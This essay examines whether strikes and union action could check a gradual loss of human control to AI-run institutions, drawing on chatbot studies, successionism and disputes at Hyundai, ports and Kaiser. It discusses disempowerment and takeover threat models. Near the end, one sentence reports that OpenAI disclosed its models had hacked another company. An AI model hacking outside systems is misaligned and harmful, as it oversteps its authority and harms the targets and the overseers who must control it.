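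*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports larger trials with 3,534 British adults. Of these, 2,028 talked every weekday for four weeks to versions of a model that acted anywhere from cold to eager for a relationship. People who talked to the eager versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, even though the appeal of those versions faded over the month. Neither the cold nor the eager versions discernibly improved psychological or social health.

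Heavier chatbot users tend to see less of other people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed 439 users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and found that those more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among 981 ChatGPT users over four weeks. But participants in both studies chose how much to use the chatbots, so people who already saw few others may have used them more.

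### Remembering how to run a strike

People learn to run a strike mostly from others who have done it. They learn how to keep a picket going in the rain, share out a hardship fund and recognise the best offer they will get. This knowledge fits Kulveit and colleagues' account well because it survives only while people pass it on.

Staff turnover can erase it quickly. If a fraction t of the workforce leaves each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, the share of today's workers who took part in a strike n years ago is

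(1 − t)^n

With 10% annual turnover, about 12% of the workforce remember a strike from 20 years ago. With 30% turnover, about 3% remember one from ten years ago, or six people in a warehouse of 200.

AI cannot have caused most of the decline in workers' experience of collective action. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 424 stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers in 1974 and five in 2009, more than a decade before ChatGPT came out. Union membership also fell for decades before generative AI. Researchers usually attribute that decline to the shrinking of manufacturing, hostile employers and changes in labour law, among other causes. Showing that AI culture weakens unions would require evidence of a faster decline than those causes alone would have produced.

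AI might even preserve some of this knowledge. A language model has probably been trained on more union handbooks than any organiser has read, and it remains available after organisers retire. But workers have to think to ask it. If enough of them take their problems to an assistant that treats each one as a private matter, a newcomer may never hear a colleague suggest a joint complaint.

### Leaflets that come back neutral

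When organisers use AI to write a leaflet, it may change what they meant to say. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a language model as they liked. About half of these 55 let the model write much of the essay, and neutral answers were nearly 70% more common among these heavy users.

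Heavy users chose to rely on the model, so they may have had no strong opinion. A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT, and had three models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and went in various directions. The models made larger changes and all pushed the essays in a similar direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. A model asked to edit a leaflet that says "we will not take orders from this system" could turn it into a balanced discussion of the system's advantages and risks.

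People who use AI for ideas may also end up with similar ones. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found that AI-generated ideas made individual stories better but more like one another. However, similar wording need not mean similar thinking. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science website. Submissions to the same contest had become more alike in wording, but he found no sign that contestants' approaches to the problems had become more alike.

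If opinions did become more alike, workers would not necessarily find it easier to act together. In Granovetter's bell-curve example, with a standard deviation of about 12.2, roughly two of the 100 people would act alone. With the same average willingness but a standard deviation of 8, fewer than one in a thousand would, so most workforces of this size would have nobody to start a strike. However, workers who already agreed on what was wrong would need less time to settle on a demand.

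None of these studies measured thresholds or anything close to readiness to strike. Cheng and colleagues asked about apologising after a quarrel, Zhao and colleagues asked about loneliness and contact, and Abdulhai and colleagues examined essays. A lonely person can still vote for a strike, perhaps partly for company, and someone who rarely apologises to friends may refuse to back down in a dispute with an employer. A more direct test would repeat Zhao and colleagues' experiment among union members in the weeks before a strike ballot, then compare how many in each group voted and how many walked out.

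### Ideas that welcome AI as a successor

Workers can strike over shifts without any view on whether humans should be in charge, but a strike over control requires them to object to AI being in charge. People who think that AI has a right to decide, or decides better, will not see its decisions as an injustice.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper, considers why some people come to welcome the replacement of humanity by AI, a view he calls successionism. He explains it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, or are used to thinking of technology as progress. Successionism eases the discomfort by treating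 AI as humanity's worthy heir and the people who build it as heroes. In Kulveit's account, an idea that removes such discomfort spreads more easily, whether or not it is true.

Kulveit thinks most of the ideas that could weaken people's willingness to resist already exist. Some people say humans are too cruel or foolish to deserve the future. Others call AI systems our children (the roboticist Hans Moravec used the phrase "mind children") or compare preferring humans to racism. Still others think losing control to AI is inevitable. AI systems may spread milder versions of these ideas when they talk about human-AI partnership or their own moral status, but developers also train them to appear harmless and often to deny being conscious. Kulveit considers the overall effect unclear. He hopes that knowing how such ideas spread can act as a "weak antibody" against them.

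Readers of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that one could explain away almost any belief this way. One cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people believe in AI catastrophe partly because they enjoy having a secret, important insight. Kulveit replied that successionism needs a special explanation because it does not help anyone predict or achieve anything, and hardly any philosophers endorse it. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on his judgment that the arguments for successionism are bad. His quotations from prominent technologists show that the view exists, but not how common it is or whether it is growing.

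His explanation also suggests that manual workers should be among the last to adopt the idea. He expects the discomfort to be greatest among people socially close to AI development. Hospital porters don't need the idea to relieve guilt about building AI, because they don't build it. Electricians who build data centres might feel a little guilt, although most probably see the work as ordinary construction. Polls showing that people fear AI will take control also suggest that few ordinary people welcome the idea.

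Resignation may be a greater danger. One reader compared AI to death, which people may deny, accept as inevitable or come to see as good, and thought acceptance was the most likely response to AI. Acceptance would discourage a strike as much as enthusiasm would. In the earlier free-riding example, a worker joined only if she thought the chance of success was at least 80%. Someone who thinks AI control is inevitable would put that chance near zero, however much she resents the prospect. Mark McManus of the plumbers' union reasoned similarly when he told AP that data centres would be built even without his members. He may have been right, and an outsider can't easily tell whether such a judgment is realistic or fatalistic.

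### Common humanity and the backlash against AI

AI might also bring workers closer together. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray tested this in six studies with 3,312 participants, reported in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020). People who had just been reminded of robot workers expressed less prejudice against other groups and were more willing to accept their members as leaders or relatives. In an economic simulation, they also paid workers from their own and other groups more equally. The last two studies suggested that robots made people think of all humans as one group, which made differences of race and religion seem smaller.

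That solidarity could help at a port whose crews come from several countries. But Nicole Wu found that Americans whose own jobs were vulnerable to automation were more hostile to immigrants and foreign trade. The results may differ because Jackson and colleagues reminded people of robots, while Wu's respondents faced a threat to their income and mostly did not name automation as a problem. If so, workers would feel more solidarity with other humans when they recognised AI as the cause of their trouble. The experiments measured attitudes shortly after a reminder, however, so they don't show whether the feeling would last through a strike of several months.

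People have also begun to show hostility to some AI products and content. In autumn 2025 New Yorkers scrawled insults on subway advertisements for Friend, an AI pendant sold as a companion. That December Merriam-Webster chose "slop", meaning low-quality content that is usually mass-produced with AI, as its word of the year. Having a dismissive word for such content makes it easier to ignore, but the word helps less against AI output that is good.

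By 2026 the backlash was affecting policy, as the halts to data-centre approvals in New York and Texas showed. Chatbot use was growing quickly at the same time, so AI has not yet made the public passive. But Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about a later time, when AI systems produce and select most of what people read and watch, and the first few years of chatbots do not show what would happen then.

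The backlash so far has been strongest against data centres, which raise local concerns about electricity and water. Opposing one usually means attending a hearing, signing a petition or voting, none of which costs a day's pay. People's opinions and actions can differ widely. Gallup found that Americans' approval of unions rose from 48% in 2009 to 68% in 2025, while the share of workers who belonged to one kept falling.

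## What organised workers have demanded over AI and automation

Strikes are better evidence of what workers will do about AI than polls on approval of unions, because strikers give up pay. Since 2024, car workers, dockworkers and hospital staff have all confronted employers over automation. They have made four kinds of demand: pay, including a share of the savings from automation; job security, such as a promise not to dismiss anyone; limits on deployment, such as a ban on driverless cranes; and a say in how the institution is run, such as a right to approve new technology before it arrives.

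Of these demands, only a say in decisions gives workers power over choices that nobody has thought of yet. A limit on machines covers only one kind of machine, and guarantees of pay and job security leave all other decisions with whoever makes them now. People still run all the employers in these disputes, so they can show whether workers notice and coordinate, but not how an AI-run institution would respond.

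### Sixty hours of strikes at Hyundai

Hyundai Motor's workers in South Korea noticed the threat about two years before any robot was due to arrive. In January 2026 the company presented Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and said it would use the robots in factories from 2028. Later that month the union warned in its newsletter that not one robot would enter without its agreement, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *현대차 노조 “노사합의 없이 로봇 ‘아틀라스’ 투입 용납 못해”* (2026). The union calculated that staffing one post around the clock takes three workers, who cost about 300 million won a year (roughly $217,000), while a robot, once bought, costs only its upkeep.

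In that year's wage talks, the Hyundai Motor union asked for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI", along with bonuses worth 30% of the previous year's net profit. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports that more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike in June. Partial strikes followed in July, and *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) presented them as a strike against Atlas. On 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years and said that about 40,000 people, including office staff, took part. But insider.gr's *Hyundai Motor* (2026) reports that the talks had stalled mainly over pay and the retirement age, so robots were one grievance among several.

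The strikes lasted 60 hours in total but cost 120 hours of production because they affected two shifts. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) gives industry estimates of about 55,200 lost vehicles, or 460 for each hour of lost production, and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in lost sales. Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) reports that Hyundai put its lost sales at more than 1 trillion won. By either figure, the workers had a great deal of leverage and used it together.

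Hyundai workers won a rise of 100,000 won ($73) in monthly base pay, a bonus of four months' salary plus 12.7 million won, 15 shares each and a promise to hire 500 production workers by 2028, according to Ahn in The Investor. On AI they got much less than they had asked for. *Hyundai Motor's union reaches tentative wage deal, averting more strikes*, a Reuters article based on a copy of the agreement, reports that the two sides agreed to discuss employment when Hyundai rolls out new businesses. The company also promised to share information about new projects. *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor* (Choi, 2026) reports that 31,166 of the union's 39,638 members voted on the deal and 61.55% of them approved it.

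It is doubtful that the strikes won even the clause on AI. Kia, in the same group, reached a deal with its own union on the same day without a strike. *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (Hong, 2026) reports that the deal included the same rise in base pay as Hyundai's and a pledge to respond jointly to changes in the industry and try to keep jobs stable. Kia's managers could see what the strikes were costing Hyundai, so the strikes may have helped Kia's workers too.

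Hyundai's union may have a stronger protection in its existing contract, which requires the company and the union to decide jointly on matters that affect employment. That clause could let the union block robots in South Korea, but the first ones are going to a plant in the US state of Georgia, where the union has no members. The day after the deal, Hyundai told investors that it still planned to use robots in Georgia, but did not say how many or for which tasks. Kim (2026), in *'아틀라스' 상용화 청사진 제자리...현대차 "2028년 HMGMA 배치"만 재확인*, suggests that the company was still testing the technology and perhaps also wanted to avoid alarming workers who had yet to vote on the deal.

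The union's own arithmetic helps explain why Hyundai would rather pay bonuses than give up robots. Its parent group has announced plans for 25,000 Atlas robots. If each replaced three workers at 100 million won a year, they would save

25,000 × 3 × 100 million = 7.5 trillion won

every year, before the cost of the robots. That is more than three times the highest estimate of what the strikes cost in sales, and lost sales overstate lost profit. No humanoid can yet replace three car workers, so the real saving could be far smaller. Still, a strike that is expensive enough to win a bonus can be much too cheap to win a permanent veto.

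### The ban on driverless cranes in American ports

Dockworkers on the east and Gulf coasts of the United States won a firmer limit. In June 2024 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), broke off national talks after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, had a gate that checked in lorries without union labour. On 1 October about 45,000 members stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas, in the first such strike since 1977.

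Forecasts of the strike's cost varied about tenfold. The Conference Board, a business research group, expected a one-week strike to cost $3.78 billion, or about $540 million a day, while analysts at the bank JPMorgan expected about $5 billion a day. The strike lasted three days. Employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63, and the workers went back to work. The two sides gave themselves until 15 January to reach an agreement on automation.

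The dockworkers' union and port employers settled their dispute a week before the deadline, with a second strike looming and President-elect Trump publicly backing the dockworkers. Nearly 99% of the members who voted ratified the contract in February 2025. It runs until September 2030 and continues an earlier ban on equipment that works without any human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated cranes, but must protect or add jobs when they do.

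The dockworkers got this enforceable limit on machines because they could close the ports again, but it does not limit AI management. A terminal could employ a person at every crane while an AI system chose which ship to berth, which containers to unload first and how many people to call in the next day.

### Australian dockworkers and the 28-hour week

The Maritime Union of Australia (MUA) is in dispute with DP World, a Dubai-owned company with four Australian container terminals. A report the union helped produce accuses DP World of planning to cut more than 1,000 jobs through automation, according to Breakbulk News' *Australia's Dockworkers Take AI Fight to Parliament*. The union demands a "social dividend" in the form of a 28-hour week with no loss of pay for everyone whose job is at risk (Sexton, 2026, *AI demands a social dividend, wharfies say*).

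A shorter working week can offset a specific amount of automation. Cutting a terminal's 35-hour week to 28 hours would reduce each person's work by a fifth, so machines could take over a fifth of the hours without anyone losing a job. If machines took over more, the union would need an even shorter week. The demand therefore covers both pay and job security, and the union accepts the machines on condition that workers share the gains.

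Nobody has struck over this claim, so DP World has lost no production, and there is no settlement. The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* (2026) reports that the union cannot legally strike until its contract ends in 2028. In 2019, when the union could strike, hundreds of DP World workers stopped work in Sydney, Brisbane and Fremantle over automation and outsourcing. A union leader told The New Daily (2019) that most of the union's claims were about protecting conditions and would not cost the company money.

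For now, the union has to rely on its existing rights. Its contracts with DP World provide for an independent panel to conciliate or arbitrate disputes over automation, which comes closer to giving workers a say in automation than anything Hyundai's workers won in August. But the two sides went to court over who could nominate the panel's members, a dispute that Shariff (2026) decided in *DP World Sydney Ltd v Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union*.

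In a second case, DP World wanted to move Fremantle's crane drivers from their cabins to desks in a nearby building, where they would work the cranes by joystick with some help from software. It expected no driver to lose a job. In *DP World (Fremantle) Ltd v Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union*, Banks-Smith (2026) had to consider whether this was automation and whether the contract's procedure applied. The new system could make it easier to hand the cranes to software later, but few people would strike over a move from a cabin to a desk, and that kind of step is easy to miss in a gradual loss of control.

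In March 2026 the Maritime Union of Australia also called on the government to regulate AI in ports, which would bind DP World's competitors too (*Maritime Union demands AI regulation to protect Australian jobs*, 2026).

### Therapists at Kaiser

The strike that came closest to addressing who makes decisions was by mental health workers rather than physical workers. On 18 March 2026 about 2,400 therapists, psychologists and social workers in Northern California struck for a day against Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care provider. According to AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns* (2026), they feared that AI would replace them, although Kaiser did not use it for therapy. Kaiser called the claim false and kept its facilities open.

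More than 23,000 nurses, almost ten for every therapist, struck in support. Their union's president told BenefitsPRO (2026) that "an injury to one of us is an injury to all of us". Nurses do a great deal of physical work that software cannot take over, so their strike in effect gave the therapists some physical leverage for a day.

The therapists were still without a contract in September. KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI* (2026) reports that Kaiser wanted to be able to outsource care, leave therapists out of clinical decision-making and refer more patients to AI therapy platforms. The union was resisting the loss of both jobs and authority over patients' treatment. Because health care is heavily regulated, it could do more than strike. In July it complained to state regulators that an algorithm was screening patients without clinicians' oversight, according to CalMatters'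 *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026).

MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* describes an agreement between the company and the Alliance of Health Care Unions that gives other Kaiser workers input into decisions about AI. Input is weaker than a veto, but Kaiser's therapists are still fighting to get it.

| Kind of demand | Who made it | Result by autumn 2026 |
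|---|---|---|
| Pay | Hyundai workers, American dockworkers | Large gains in both disputes |
| Job security | Hyundai workers, Australian dockworkers | Talks and 500 new jobs at Hyundai; undecided in Australia |
| Limits on deployment | American dockworkers, Kaiser therapists | Ban on fully automated equipment until 2030; undecided at Kaiser |
| A say | Hyundai workers (approval of each robot), Kaiser therapists (role in clinical decisions) | Information and discussion at Hyundai; undecided at Kaiser |

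The workers with the most leverage won money quickly, but the Hyundai union gave up the demand that would have given it a veto and fell back on discussion. A company can budget for a pay rise more easily than for a veto, whose cost it cannot know in advance. Four disputes are too few to establish a rule, and they are among the best-publicised, so less publicised agreements may look different.

### Whether a strike over jobs can restrain an AI-run institution

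A strike can change what a port's managers, human or AI, are able to do later, even if nobody on the picket line is thinking about who runs the port. The American ban on fully automated equipment keeps people at the cranes, which protects the ILA's ability to close the ports when the contract ends.

The earlier example of ten losses, each costing a workforce 3 units, shows how much this can be worth. A strike cost 10 and never paid if it only recovered past losses, because the chance of winning kept falling. But if a staffing rule kept the chance of winning at 80%, such a strike at step n would be worth

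0.8 × 3n

which is 9.6 at step four and 12 at step five. From the fifth step onwards it would pay, even for workers who had foreseen nothing and looked only at what they had already lost. A rule meant to save jobs would have given them time to notice.

Job disputes can also make a gradual change easier to see. If a company has to tell the union before it brings in a new system, the change has a date and someone is responsible for reading the notice. Hyundai's promise to share information could help if the union asks about decisions as well as headcount.

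There are good reasons to doubt that this is enough. A staffing rule protects workers' leverage only where it applies and only while the contract lasts, and an institution can expand somewhere else, as Hyundai is doing in Georgia. An AI system in charge of Hyundai could have signed the August agreement and given up only money and some information. Well-paid workers with secure jobs may even come to defend the institution, much as the building trades defend data centres.

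A strike over jobs can stop an AI-run institution from doing some things and preserve the means to stop it from doing others, but it cannot determine the institution's purpose. To influence that purpose, someone would still have to use the workers' leverage while it lasted.

### Unions that struck for other people

Some unions have persuaded members to use their leverage for aims far beyond their own jobs. *In the Interest of Others* (2013), by the political scientists John Ahlquist and Margaret Levi, compares four transport workers' unions. Two often acted on political causes: the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), on the American west coast, and the Waterside Workers' Federation, which later became part of the Maritime Union of Australia (MUA). The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and the Teamsters mostly kept to pay and conditions.

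Dockworkers' political stoppages were sometimes costly and did not raise anyone's wages. In 1938 Australian dockworkers refused to load pig iron for Japan, which was at war with China, and a few years later they held up Dutch ships in support of Indonesian independence. On 1 May 2008 the ILWU shut the US west-coast ports for a day to protest against the war in Iraq.

Ahlquist and Levi argue that such unions begin with ordinary bargaining. Leaders who win good contracts earn their members' trust, and can then ask them to do something for others. Members might suspect their leaders of using them, so the leaders accept limits such as modest salaries and rules that make it easy to vote them out. Members also learn about distant events from a union they have reason to believe, and expect their colleagues to join in because they have done so before. Ahlquist and Levi call the people with whom members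 feel they share a future a "community of fate", and argue that a union can enlarge it. The ILWU's motto, "an injury to one is an injury to all", is almost exactly what the nurses' president said at Kaiser.

In mobilisation theory, workers usually feel an injustice first and then look for a way to act on it. In this account, the union already exists and brings the cause to its members. Crane drivers might not notice a loss of control by themselves, but a union that already knew how to strike over wages could explain what was happening and ask them to act.

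People who care about distant wars may be more likely to become active in the ILWU, which could explain some of the evidence. In a later study with Amanda Clayton, Ahlquist and Levi surveyed members and comparable non-members about trade, because dockworkers profit from it but the ILWU opposes free-trade agreements. Membership did seem to shift people's views towards the union's. But a day's stoppage against a war is much less risky than a long strike against an employer trying to automate your job. A few dozen dockworkers' unions have this kind of tradition, and most physical workers have no union at all.

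The law also restricts political strikes. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that the ILA's refusal to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan was an illegal boycott of companies outside any labour dispute. The tradition of political strikes can also fade. The World Socialist Web Site's *MUA keeps Australian dockworkers out of international anti-war strikes* (November 2026) accused the union's leaders of keeping members at work while dockworkers abroad struck. The site is generally hostile to union officials, so its account of their motives may be biased, but the article suggests that the successors of the 1938 dockers do not strike over every war.

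### One expiry date for many contracts

A union that wants to widen its aims also needs allies who are free to strike when it does. In 2023 the United Auto Workers (UAW) struck General Motors, Ford and Stellantis for six weeks, then signed contracts that end on 30 April 2028. Its president, Shawn Fain, wants other unions whose contracts end then to strike alongside it from 1 May.

The plan avoids both no-strike clauses and American restrictions on sympathy strikes, because each union would strike against its own employer after its own contract had expired. Publishing the date also makes it common knowledge, so a hospital porter in Chicago and a welder in Detroit who have never met each know that the other knows it.

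A shared contract expiry date lets unions strike together but doesn't ensure that they will, or that they will make the same demands. Fain has spoken of shorter hours, health care and pensions, and a campaign on those issues might not address who controls AI. Employers also know the date and can build up stocks or settle early. A plan announced in 2023 for 2028 may be too slow if the loss of control happens within two or three years.

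The UAW has shown how a union can extend its demands from pay to management's decisions. Its 2023 contracts gave it the right to strike over plant closures. When Stellantis delayed the promised reopening of a factory in Belvidere, Illinois, the union threatened to strike, and in January 2025 the company confirmed that it would reopen the plant. Weak sales, a change of chief executive and a new president in Washington may also have influenced the decision. The dispute was about jobs, but the union was contesting where a company invests, one of the decisions an AI-run institution would make.

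### Employees who build AI

The workers who have spoken most directly about control are those who build AI systems. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI development could outrun people's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One copy of the statement had 1,171 signatures. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, report that the signers came from nearly a dozen firms.

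None of the car workers or dockworkers made a demand of this kind. The signers noticed a danger before it had fully arrived, named a cause, and directed their demand at a government because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, John Schulman, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A public list of signers establishes common knowledge better than private conversations do.

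It also made taking part safer. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July contains 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures, almost a quarter of the total. Others had less to fear because their bosses had signed too, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The bosses' support makes the letter hard to interpret as a use of workers' power. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing development. The signers did not threaten to stop work. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for ways to coordinate in future, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The modest request probably attracted more signatures, but signing required much less of a person than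 joining the Hyundai strikes.

Employees at AI companies have shown that they can do more. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He was back within days. The staff changed who ran the company despite having no union or physical leverage. They had scarce skills, a rival employer ready to hire them and valuable shares at stake, and they all wanted Altman back. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

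Both of those campaigns sought to reverse one decision at one company. Pacing AI development worldwide is a much larger aim, and AI companies could replace employees who refused to develop AI, or move more of their work to AI. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If those companies are right, their employees, who are best placed to notice a loss of control, may lose their leverage years before the electricians who wire the data centres.
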